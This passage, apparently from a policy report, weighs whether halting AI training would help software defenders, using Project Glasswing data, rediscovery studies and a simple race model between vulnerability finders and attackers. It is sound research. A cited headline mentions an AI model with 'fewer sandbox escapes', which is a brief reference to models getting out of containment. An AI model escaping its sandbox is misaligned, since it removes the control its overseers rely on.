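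Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect could be a reasonable gamble while skilled attackers were scarce and mostly ignored dull companies. Like Zhuo and colleagues, they expect AI to make each extra attack cheaper, and they also expect it to produce exploits sooner. They conclude that these companies will need to install fixes faster than even the best defenders do now.

The WordPress case supports the point about speed, because a business that used the full two weeks its policy allowed would have been open to mass attacks for about 12 days. Even the better-run third of British businesses could have installed the fix too late, and having a policy does not prove that a business follows it.

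But a forced update helps a business that pays no attention to security. A bakery with a website hosted by an ordinary hosting company may have had the fix before its owner heard of the flaw, while a bank was still carefully testing the update. Trailing-edge organisations gain little from faster fixes that they must install themselves. They gain nothing when the flaw is in software a contractor wrote for them years ago, because nobody is looking for its flaws or fixing them.

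### What faster delivery can replace

Faster delivery shortens only the time between a fix's release and its installation. The full takeover had been possible in released versions of WordPress for about seven months before Kues found it, and one of the two flaws was older. The update system could not fix either flaw until he reported them. If a criminal had run the same $25 search first, the earliest victims would have had no fix to install.

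According to VulnCheck, 23% of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were under attack by the day their CVE entry appeared. Installing fixes immediately might in principle have protected everyone from the other 77%. The real share is lower because some early attacks go unnoticed and some products never get a fix.

Update systems and firewall rules would keep working during a training halt, and software makers could extend automatic updates to more products. Defenders would also still have GPT-5.6 Sol. If a halt had begun before that model existed, the flaws might have gone undiscovered for longer, since Kues considers the model much better at this work than GPT-5.5, but attackers would not have had it either.

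Better bug finding can even hurt customers who install updates slowly. Attackers can study each published fix to locate the flaw, so a company that takes 43 days to install it is exposed for most of that time. If a new model doubled the number of fixes, the company would have twice as many to test with the same staff. It would still benefit from fixes for flaws that attackers were about to find themselves, but it would have been safer if the other flaws had never been found.

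## Project Glasswing: what a new model added for firms that already had these advantages

In the spring of 2026, a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, roughly doubled the number of flaws that some of the world's largest software makers published. Anthropic had given these companies early access to the model through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. They already had their own source code, telemetry, private reports and large security teams. Chinese technology firms also had their own source code, but Anthropic does not let them use its models. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of what a better model adds for a software maker that already has white-box access.

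Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London makes this comparison in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), using the public records of about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026.

### Who received the model, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom. Anthropic also gave more than 40 unnamed organisations access to its new model, Mythos, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using it. By then Mythos had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without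 detecting the problem.

IBM joined in May. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The start date is slightly imprecise because many partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the launch. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Signals a New Era in AI-Powered Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that on 26 March a configuration error at Anthropic exposed unpublished material, including a draft blog post about the model. Other firms and attackers may have learned of Mythos from the draft, but the leak did not give them access to it. Mosk counts the launch partners as having access from April and IBM from May, and uses February as the last month before any launch partner had early access.

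Chinese firms could use Chinese models, which were much weaker at this work. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in writing exploits for known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. The best public American model, GPT-5.5, scored 40.7. Mosk's study therefore measures what Mythos added over weaker AI rather than over no AI.

### How the comparison works

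Suppose the photo viewer's maker gets a new model and a camera company does not. The viewer's maker goes from publishing 20 flaws a month to 50, a factor of 2.5, while the camera company goes from 5 to 6, a factor of 1.2. Something other than the model presumably caused the camera company's increase, and it might have affected the viewer's maker too. To adjust for that, divide 2.5 by 1.2, which gives about 2.1, so the model roughly doubled the number of flaws the viewer's maker published.

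This method is called difference-in-differences, because it takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other. Mosk uses logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

(ln 50 − ln 20) − (ln 6 − ln 5) = 0.916 − 0.182 = 0.734, and e^0.734 ≈ 2.1

The answer is right only if the two companies would have grown at the same rate without the model. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can check whether they grew at similar rates beforehand.

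Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. He adjusted for each firm's usual monthly count and for anything that affected all firms in the same month. He added one to every count before taking logarithms, because many firms published nothing in some months and zero has no logarithm.

The result was 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. That is about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of 29 before the launch. With only 13 firms, one or two unusual ones could distort the result, so Mosk repeated the calculation leaving out each firm in turn. The increase was always between about 100% and 140%.

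He also ran a placebo test using April 2025, a year early, as the launch date. An effect there would have cast doubt on the method, but the test found a change of about −3%, well within the range of chance. The two groups had not clearly diverged before March 2026 either.

#### Weak points in the comparison

Mosk found no sign that China's government had made the Chinese firms publish fewer flaws in 2026, a change that would have made them a poor comparison group. China's rule requiring firms to report flaws to a ministry had not changed since 2021, and the number of flaws that Chinese makers published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month.

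A more serious problem is that the Chinese group is mostly router makers, such as Tenda and TOTOLINK, whose published flaws are almost all found by outsiders. Before the launch, these firms' own teams were explicitly credited with only 0.2% of these flaws, so the records show very little about what Chinese firms find by testing their own source code.

Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Relative to this group, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence was weaker. This comparison had to stop in May, before the programme expanded, so it covers two months of access. Some of the 26 firms may also have had Mythos already. Anthropic cites one of them, Cloudflare, as a user of the model in its progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026). If several firms in the comparison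 group had the model, the 40% figure understates its effect.

Another difficulty is that Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting in February, the increase after the launch falls to about 63%, and the February change accounts for another 57%. The two effects are hard to separate because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March. Even so, a fair part of the doubling may have come from Opus 4.6, which any American company could buy.

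### What the firms found

The flaws that could do the most damage increased the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, roughly doubled, as did flaws that can't be confirmed automatically, such as a missing check of a user's permissions. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a similar jump across notable organisations, which published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos.

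Mosk found evidence that the firms were publishing new discoveries rather than a backlog of flaws they had known about for years. Heммeasured how long each CVE number had been reserved before publication, since a maker usually reserves one when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. The number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not increase, while the number of newer ones rose sharply. The median wait at Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22. However, a firm that finds a flaw itself may not reserve a number until the fix is ready, so a short wait does not always mean a recent discovery. In May, Anthropic also began letting partners share their findings outside the programme (Quartz, 2026), which may have affected when some flaws were published.

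#### Who found them

Public records often leave out who found a flaw. Mosk filled many of the gaps using software makers' advisories, bug bounty programmes (which pay outsiders for valid reports) and notes attached to code changes. This let him identify a finder for 73% of the flaws in his data.

| Finder | Flaws per Glasswing firm per month, before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 |
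| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| No finder named | 7.3 | 29.7 |
| Total | 29.2 | 115.5 |

The total nearly quadrupled, which is more than Mosk's main estimate. Microsoft and Google dominate these averages because they publish so many flaws. Mosk's estimate instead gives every firm equal weight and subtracts the increase at Chinese firms.

The number of flaws found by the firms' own teams rose eightfold, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. The largest firms must account for most of this increase, because when each firm is weighted equally, the increase relative to Chinese firms is only about 78%. Flaws found by the firms' own teams also make up only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths when including flaws that a maker's own advisory lists without crediting anyone.

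Outsiders contributed more of the increase than the firms' own teams did, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos. Much of the outsiders' increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Many of these newcomers probably used public AI models, although Mosk has no data on which tools they used.

Compared with outside researchers who had never worked on the Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other companies outside China. Mosk infers that these experienced researchers moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos, which would spread some of the benefit to companies outside the programme. But the decline may have begun earlier, and bounties were also changing. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports about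 open-source software, had been paused since March and later cut its rewards by up to 75% (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*).

#### The 13.3% figure

From January 2024 to March 2026, the Glasswing firms' own teams were explicitly credited with only 13.3% of the flaws published in their products. Outsiders found 62%, and the rest had no named finder. White-box access seems to have brought the firms little benefit, since most outsiders examining Windows or an iPhone do not have the source code.

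But the figure leaves out much of what the firms found. The share rises to 24.7% if one also counts flaws that a maker's advisory lists without credit and Linux fixes with no named reporter. Flaws that a firm repairs before release normally get no CVE, so the bugs SAGE found while Microsoft was developing Windows 7 would not appear in a count like this. The published record consists mostly of flaws that got past the maker's own testing, and outsiders find many of those.

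Firms can also repair their online services without telling anyone. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare CVEs for April and May, and about one a month over the summer. JPMorganChase, a launch partner, published no CVEs in almost three years.

So 13.3% is not the share of all flaws that makers find for themselves, and nobody outside these firms knows that share. Still, outsiders were regularly finding flaws that the makers had shipped, despite the makers' source code and years of private testing. (Some of them had the source as well, because Linux and much of Google's Chrome are open source.)

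### Whether repairs kept up

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write fixes. Mosk checked this using flaws reported to software makers by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which records the dates of both the report and the fix. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms took no longer to fix flaws than before, and he can rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, who had no access to Mythos, still took a median of one day to fix a flaw after its publication.

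However, these figures include only flaws that were fixed and published. The Zero Day Initiative issues an advisory once a fix is out, so a report still in a maker's queue would be missing. This omission affects every maker, but it could hide delays at firms whose queues were growing.

Many flaws seem to be waiting for a fix. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, most of them not yet public. Anthropic had also been scanning open-source projects and had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the list, but only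 15 more had been marked as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because Anthropic has said that some projects repair flaws without an advisory.

Mosk's result is therefore good evidence that large firms kept up with the flaws they chose to publish, but not that they kept up with everything Mythos found. Volunteers maintaining open-source projects clearly did not keep up.

### Fewer attacks per flaw, but not fewer attacks

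Publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look, so twice as many disclosures could have led to more attacks. Mosk checked for public evidence of an attack within one or three months of each flaw's publication. He counted a flaw as a zero-day if the evidence appeared on or before the day of publication.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Change relative to Chinese firms | Change relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms |
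|---|---|---|
| Share attacked within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share attacked within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share that were zero-days | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number attacked within three months | Too few Chinese cases to estimate | No clear change |

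The chance that a published flaw was a zero-day therefore fell by about 70% in one comparison and 60% in the other. The bottom row matters more to the people under attack, though these drops sound like large gains for defenders.

The share of the Glasswing firms' published flaws that attackers used within three months fell from 1.9% before the launch to 1.0% in April and May. It fell because the number of published flaws rose from about 340 a month to about 670, while attackers still used about 6.5 of each month's flaws. Mosk calls this dilution. He estimates a larger fall, of about two thirds, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

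Dilution affects the zero-day share especially strongly. Makers learn about many zero-days by noticing an attack, while a model that scans source code mostly finds flaws nobody is exploiting yet. Adding many of these flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

If Mythos had been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, the number of zero-days should eventually have fallen, but it has not clearly done so yet. The evidence is weak either way. The Glasswing firms had only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of those used in 2026 before the launch. For flaws attacked within three months, Mosk's estimate, given its standard error, is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The comparison of numbers also includes only flaws published up to May, so it misses the jump to 22 zero-days, across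 all makers, that Google's researchers counted in August.

In his abstract, Mosk states the result more strongly, concluding that frontier AI helped defenders fix more flaws before attackers exploited them. This is true in that the firms fixed many flaws nobody had attacked, but we don't know whether anyone would have attacked them. In the body of the paper, he describes the lower probability of exploitation as "suggestive rather than established".

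The lack of a clear rise in attacks is still moderately good news, because the new flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard score for predicting attacks, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Attackers may not have had the time or staff to use them all. Similarly, VulnCheck found known attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. Many of the rest are recent, and attackers may use some of them later.

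### Two conclusions about a halt

An opponent of a halt can point out that these companies had source code, telemetry and large security teams, yet shipped many serious flaws that they found only once they had Mythos. The next model might reveal just as many, and a halt would leave those flaws for attackers to find.

A supporter can reply, as in the Firefox case, that Mythos already exists. If a halt had begun in March 2026, the 13 firms would have lost roughly 470 disclosures a month, on Mosk's main estimate. A halt beginning in December would leave them with Mythos Preview and its successors, including Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Since October, more defenders have been able to apply for access to these models with weaker safeguards.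 Under a halt, defenders would miss out on whatever the next models would have added, which Mosk's comparison cannot measure.

#### Selection and money

The partners Anthropic chose were large companies whose software many others rely on. They had staff to check findings and write fixes, so a small software maker given the same model might gain much less. They may also have already planned to search their code for flaws more thoroughly in 2026, which would make the model look more useful than it was.

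The firms in Project Glasswing also received money to run Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) argues that the increase in flaws found may reflect a surge in spending as well as a better model. It gives the example of curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was far ahead at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws matter. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* goes further, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

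If spending explains much of the increase, the case against a halt is weaker, because firms could keep spending more on existing models. But curl is only one project, and it had already undergone far more AI testing than most software. The Firefox results suggest that the model mattered too, though Mozilla had also improved its methods.

#### Flaws that remain

Mosk counts the flaws that firms disclosed but cannot count those still hidden. Removing an extra 36 flaws a month would make a real difference within a year or two if a company's products contain 1,000 undiscovered flaws, but it would barely affect attackers if they contain 100,000. The argument against a halt depends on there being many flaws that Mythos cannot find but a successor could, and the published counts cannot confirm that or rule it out.

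Project Glasswing's results suggest that existing models have left plenty of work to do. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that a survey of some Glasswing partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 2,800 extra disclosures in six months from the 13 firms he studied. The two figures cover different organisations, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

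Partners may have quietly fixed most of the 129,000 flaws in their own services and internal software. In that case, Mosk greatly understates how much Mythos helped defenders, and losing its successor could leave them much worse off. But most of the flaws may still be unfixed, in which case a stronger model would mainly add to a backlog that engineers cannot clear. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many of the verified flaws its partners have fixed.

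#### Installation

Mosk can see when a software maker releases a fix but not when anyone installs it, so he cannot show that users became safer. That limits both arguments, because customers who install fixes slowly gain little when a flaw is found early, whichever model finds it.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a quarantine, which slows the spread of a disease but doesn't cure it. They argue that defenders will waste the extra time unless somebody turns the models into tools that hospitals and water utilities can use, and sends people to help install them. They estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about eight months. If that holds for Mythos Preview, anyone will be able to download a comparable model from about December 2026 and use it to look for any of the 129,000 flaws that partners have not fixed or customers have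 not patched.

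## Who finds the flaw first: a model of the race with and without a halt

Project Glasswing's partners fixed many flaws, but nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found. A fix protects a user only if it reaches that user's machine before an attacker learns of the flaw. A simple model shows how the outcome of this race depends on how fast each side finds flaws and how long a fix takes to arrive. Nobody has measured these rates and delays well, so most of the numbers below are invented. They are useful for comparing a halt with its alternatives, but not for predicting how often defenders will win.

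### Anderson's equivalence argument

In 2002, supporters of open source believed that publishing a program's code made it safer because more people could look for mistakes, while opponents believed that it helped attackers. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, argued that under ideal conditions publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

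His argument starts from the fact that testers find the easy bugs first. A bug that causes a failure every ten minutes turns up almost at once, while one that causes a failure every million hours may take a million hours to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was to begin with. Doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate, because the remaining bugs are rare.

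Suppose *K* is 1 and testers have spent 10,000 hours on the photo viewer with its source code. An attacker who also has the source has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the next hour. Now suppose nobody has the source, and every flaw takes five times as long to find without it. In 10,000 hours the testers then find only as many flaws as they would in 2,000 hours with the source, so more flaws remain. But the attacker also works five times more slowly, so their chance of finding one in the next hour is still about 1 in 10,000.

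If the testers have the source (white-box access) and the attacker does not, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000. Anderson expected this advantage to fade quickly, because a large product has dozens of testers inside the company and perhaps tens of thousands outside. Even if the source made each of 50 employees as productive as 100 outsiders, 20,000 outside testers would do four times as much work. That objection is weaker now that a software company can run thousands of copies of an AI model on its own code.

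The size of the advantage is uncertain. Anderson's later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate that finding a bug in mature software takes three to five times as long without the source. The AI agents that Yang and colleagues tested found 63% more flaws with the source than without it. This suggests a smaller benefit, though counting flaws found within a fixed budget is not quite the same as measuring the time taken to find one.

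The later paper also lists the assumptions behind the equivalence: the program has enough bugs for luck to average out, the bugs are independent and statistically alike, people find them at random, and the maker fixes each one immediately.

A maker's private knowledge gives it an advantage that some of these assumptions leave out. Telemetry and private reports from researchers make its search less random. A crash report like the one John Lambert opened in 2008, for example, can point to the flaw an attacker is using. The model also assumes immediate repair, but in practice repairs can be delayed, which helps the attacker. Anderson mentions an old study of IBM's mainframes in which the company fixed bugs the eighth time somebody reported them.

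Like published source code, a new AI model that everyone can use makes flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. Under Anderson's ideal conditions, neither the model nor a halt would favour either side. The case for or against a halt therefore depends on how reality differs from those conditions.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Slow repair does little harm if attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders find. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) that such rediscovery is rare. If he is right, searching for flaws may do harm, because each published fix tells attackers about a flaw they would otherwise have missed.

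Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) tested this using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. He asked people whom Microsoft had credited with the same flaw whether they had worked independently. For 14 of 182 credited flaws (7.7%), at least two people had found the flaw separately before Microsoft released a fix. The true share was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

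Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND. After a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws. CyberScoop reported that the share was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, but Herr and colleagues had to correct its first version. That version, from July 2017, reported that other people rediscovered 12.57% of Chrome's flaws within 60 days. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might explain up to a third of all zero-days detected each year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that Google's own testing system had filed many of the duplicate Chrome reports automatically, and that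 some people had reported the same flaw twice. The claim about government secrets was only a thought experiment.

The revised version, published in October, covers 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. For 12.7% of them, at least two parties had reported the same flaw. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that project's records are incomplete. They list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams found within days of each other in 2014.

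The RAND figure is probably lower because it comes from flaws that someone had kept for use in attacks, and these may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people reported to the maker, often for a reward. The studies also used different periods, and Herr and Ablon point out in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* that this can change the percentage a great deal. None of these studies could observe an attacker who found a flaw and told nobody.

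#### Rediscovery with AI

The newer evidence comes mostly from people who receive security reports. In April 2026, Clemens Lang of Red Hat wrote in a message archived by Openwall that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before embargoes had ended. In May, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that people had reported "maybe a third" of the project's valid security bugs more than once.

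The Linux kernel's security team had a similar experience. Its documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), describes how bugs found with AI appear "simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Tom's Hardware reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, concluded that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". The project now asks people to send these reports straight to the relevant maintainers and treat the flaws as public.

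Bagnall's figure of a third is well above the older estimates, but it was a guess, and he gave no time period. Some of the increase may reflect more people looking. Overlap also depends on how they look. In August, PentesterLab (2026) described an experiment in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Agents that shared a forum and divided up the work found many flaws that agents working separately missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. People who give the same model the same simple instructions probably find many of the same flaws, while those with a better method may have some of their discoveries to themselves for longer.

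### A formula for the race

Suppose the photo viewer is already on sale and contains a flaw that nobody knows about. The maker finds flaws like this at a rate of *d* per month, and all attackers together find them at a rate of *a* per month. At a rate of 0.2, finding the flaw takes five months on average. Once the maker finds the flaw, it needs *T* months to write a fix, test it and get it onto a particular user's machine.

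The user is safe from this flaw if two things happen:

1. The maker finds it first. If both sides search independently at constant rates, the chance of this is *d*/(*d* + *a*).
2. No attacker finds it during the delay. The chance of this is e^(−*aT*), which shrinks as attackers get faster or the delay gets longer.

Multiplying these gives the chance that the user installs the fix in time:

*d*/(*d* + *a*) × e^(−*aT*)

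The table uses invented rates and a delay of two months.

| | Defender's rate | Attackers' rate | Defender finds it first | No attacker finds it during the delay | Fix arrives in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Both five times faster | 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Only the defender faster | 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 86% |

When both sides speed up equally, the maker is as likely as before to find the flaw first. The user is still worse off, because attackers can search much more in the same two months. With no delay (*T* = 0), the chance would stay at 80% however fast both sides became, which is essentially Anderson's result.

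The maker and its customers would have to cut the delay to a fifth, or about 12 days, to cancel out a fivefold increase in both rates. Finding flaws faster cannot make up for a long delay. If attackers are five times faster and the delay is still two months, even a maker that finds the flaw instantly has a 61% chance of protecting the user.

The size of this effect depends on how often attackers find the same flaws. RAND's rediscovery figure of 5.7% a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.005 a month. At that rate, the same defender delivers the fix in time in 97% of cases, and making both sides five times faster lowers this only to 93%. In the revised Chrome data, other people found 6.9% of the flaws again within a month, a rate of about 0.07. At that rate, the defender's chance is 64%, and it falls to 37% when both sides speed up. If AI has made rediscovery common, a halt would do more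 to preserve the defender's chance of fixing a flaw in time.

### After the fix becomes visible

The formula so far treats the delay as one period, but attackers learn much more once they can see the fix. Software makers sometimes mix a fix with unrelated changes to hide it, as Sophos did in 2020. Louis Nyffenegger wrote in July 2026 for PentesterLab, the training company he founded, that he doubts this still hides the fix well, because AI models do not get tired of reading.

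The delay therefore needs two parts. Suppose the flaw stays secret for *S* months while attackers search at the rate *a*. The fix is then public for *P* months before the user installs it, and attackers work out the flaw at a higher rate, *b*. The chance that the fix arrives in time becomes:

*d*/(*d* + *a*) × e^(−(*aS* + *bP*))

With the original rates, six weeks of secrecy, two weeks to install the fix and a public rate of 1 a month, the chance falls from 72% to 45%, even though the total delay is still two months. If the user installs the fix in three days, the chance rises to 67%, which recovers most of the loss. WordPress showed in July that a project can send a fix to many sites this quickly.

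In this example, making only the defender five times faster at finding flaws raises the chance from 45% to 54%. Halving both parts of the delay instead raises it to 60%. Other numbers could change the ranking, but software makers could shorten delays with existing tools.

The formula also suggests that embargoes are valuable while *a* is much lower than *b*. If several people are finding the same flaw each week, the two rates are close, and keeping the report private mostly stops users from protecting themselves. This supports the Linux policy for flaws that a simple request to an AI model reveals, but not for flaws that take unusual skill to find.

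### Comparing a halt with continued progress

An effective halt freezes the quality of both sides' models. Without a halt, a new model might reach everybody at once, or defenders might get it some months earlier. A halt might also bind only the makers of defenders' models. The table compares these cases using the original rates. It assumes that a new model makes its users five times faster and, for simplicity, that the flaw stays secret throughout the delay. The last column shows a software maker with a year-long repair queue.

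| Scenario | Chance with a two-month delay | Chance with a twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halt on both sides | 72% | 44% |
| New model reaches everybody at once | 49% | 4% |
| Defenders get it eight months before attackers | 86% | 20% |
| Attackers never get it | 86% | 52% |
| Only attackers get it, because the halt does not bind their suppliers | 27% | 2% |

Giving defenders the model eight months before attackers is better than a halt if the software's maker fixes flaws quickly, but worse if the maker is slow, because attackers then get the model before the flaw is fixed. Ee and Kraprayoon think open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly eight months.

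The head start defenders need depends on the delay. With a two-month delay, their chance of winning the race is 49% with no head start, 59% with one month, 72% with two and 84% with four. In this formula, a head start as long as the delay always gives the same result as a halt, which here is 72%. Early access is therefore better for defenders than a halt only if it lasts longer than they take to deliver fixes, and each later model would need a similar head start. Glasswing's partners had early access and large engineering teams, so they may have met this condition for many flaws. Makers outside the programme had no head start, though some of them benefited from fixes to shared code.

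A head start for defenders or a halt on new models does little for people who take months to install a published fix, because existing models can already help attackers work out the flaw from the fix.

The bottom row of the table gives the strongest argument against a halt. If attackers' models improve and defenders' models do not, users are much worse off than if everybody gets the new model. Someone who expects widespread cheating can therefore accept the formula and still oppose a halt. A supporter has to show that inspectors could detect secret training, or that the halt would cover the companies that release open-weight models.

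The formula covers only who eventually wins, so it leaves out one benefit of slower searching. At the original rates, someone finds a given flaw after four months on average, compared with about 24 days when both sides are five times faster. Progress shared by both sides therefore leads to more losses, and they come sooner. During a halt, some flaws would stay unknown until the maker replaced the product, so nobody would ever exploit them.

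### What keeps changing during a halt

#### Better methods with old models

People would keep learning to use existing models. Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents shows how much organisation can matter. Claw Times reports that Ben Harris, who runs the security company watchTowr, told CNBC that researchers were reproducing flaws found by Mythos through "clever orchestration of public models". This is weaker evidence, because the researchers knew Mythos had found something in the code they were searching.

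If better methods double both rates, defenders' chance with a two-month delay falls from 72% to 65%. If attackers double their rate and defenders do not improve, it falls to 55%. This could happen just because more criminals start using models that defenders already have. A halt would slow changes in the race, but defenders' chance would not stay at 72%.

#### More computing power

A halt on training might let companies build more data centres and run existing models for longer. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that this may favour attackers. Suppose the photo viewer has 100 parts and a thorough search of each costs $1,000. The maker has to spend $100,000 to search them all, while an attacker can pick one part and spend $1,000.

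Anderson answered an older version of this argument by reasoning that if flaws are spread evenly, an attacker gains nothing by concentrating the search on one part of the code, because that part is no more likely to contain a flaw than any other. The attacker does gain an advantage if they can guess which part has been tested least. The maker can reduce that advantage by spending more on its neglected code.

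The cost per user also matters. One search by the maker can protect millions of customers. But Schneier points out in his essay for Schneier on Security that attackers can also spread their costs, because they can use one flaw against many targets. He suggests that defenders share what they find, and that everyone who benefits from a fix could pay the person who found the flaw. Without sharing, each defender has to pay for its own search.

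#### New code

Programmers would keep adding flaws during a halt. Anderson expected recently added code to determine a program's reliability, and a software maker that adds features quickly enough can cancel out all its repairs.

New code also benefits most from continued progress. Suppose programmers finish a closed-source routine six months before release, and only the maker can search it during that time. At a rate of 0.2 a month, the maker has a 70% chance of finding a given flaw before release. If it misses the flaw, the ordinary race begins at release. Across both stages, the chance of protecting the user is about 92%. If everybody is five times faster, the maker almost always finds the flaw before release, and the overall chance is above 99%.

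A new model that everyone gets at once is therefore better than a halt for new closed-source code, but worse for flaws in products already on sale. The figure of more than 99% is far too optimistic because some flaws are much harder to find than others, but the comparison should still hold if the new model is better at finding them. During a halt, a maker could get part of the same benefit by running an existing model for longer before releasing its product.

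A halt might also keep code less safe than it could be. Schneier wrote in April that AI models often produced insecure code but were improving, and that a model that could write flawless code would give defenders an enormous advantage. Programmers would keep using existing models during a halt, even though the next generation might have made fewer mistakes.

### Where the formula misleads

The formula uses the same rates for every flaw, but in practice the rates vary. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. This is partly because makers fix many flaws within a few months, after which people have little reason to report them again. But a new tool or technique may also lead several people to the same easy flaw at once. For such flaws, the first few weeks after a report are more dangerous than a constant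 rate implies.

If both sides use the same model, their searches are also not independent. When a maker finds a flaw with a public model, attackers using that model are more likely to find it soon. This gives the maker another reason to run public models on its own code first.

A more serious problem is that an attacker may need only one flaw. If the photo viewer has ten flaws and each has a 72% chance of a timely fix, the chance that all ten are fixed in time is only 4%. Raising the chance for each flaw to 86% raises the chance for all ten to 23%, so the 86% figure is not the share of users who are safe.

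Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Rescorla also concludes that a defender has to work much harder than an attacker "to prevent a single penetration". For a program like this, finding flaws faster hardly helps the defender. The maker would do better to change the design so that a whole group of flaws becomes useless to attackers, as Mozilla did when it blocked a common way of escaping Firefox's sandbox.

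Good design can also require an attacker to exploit several flaws at once. Suppose an attack on the photo viewer needs two flaws, and fixing either one stops it. If attackers beat the fix 28% of the time for each flaw, they get both about 8% of the time. When both sides speed up, defenders fix each flaw first 49% of the time, so attackers beat each fix 51% of the time and get both flaws about 26% of the time. Shared progress is still worse for the user, but the risk is much smaller than for a single flaw.

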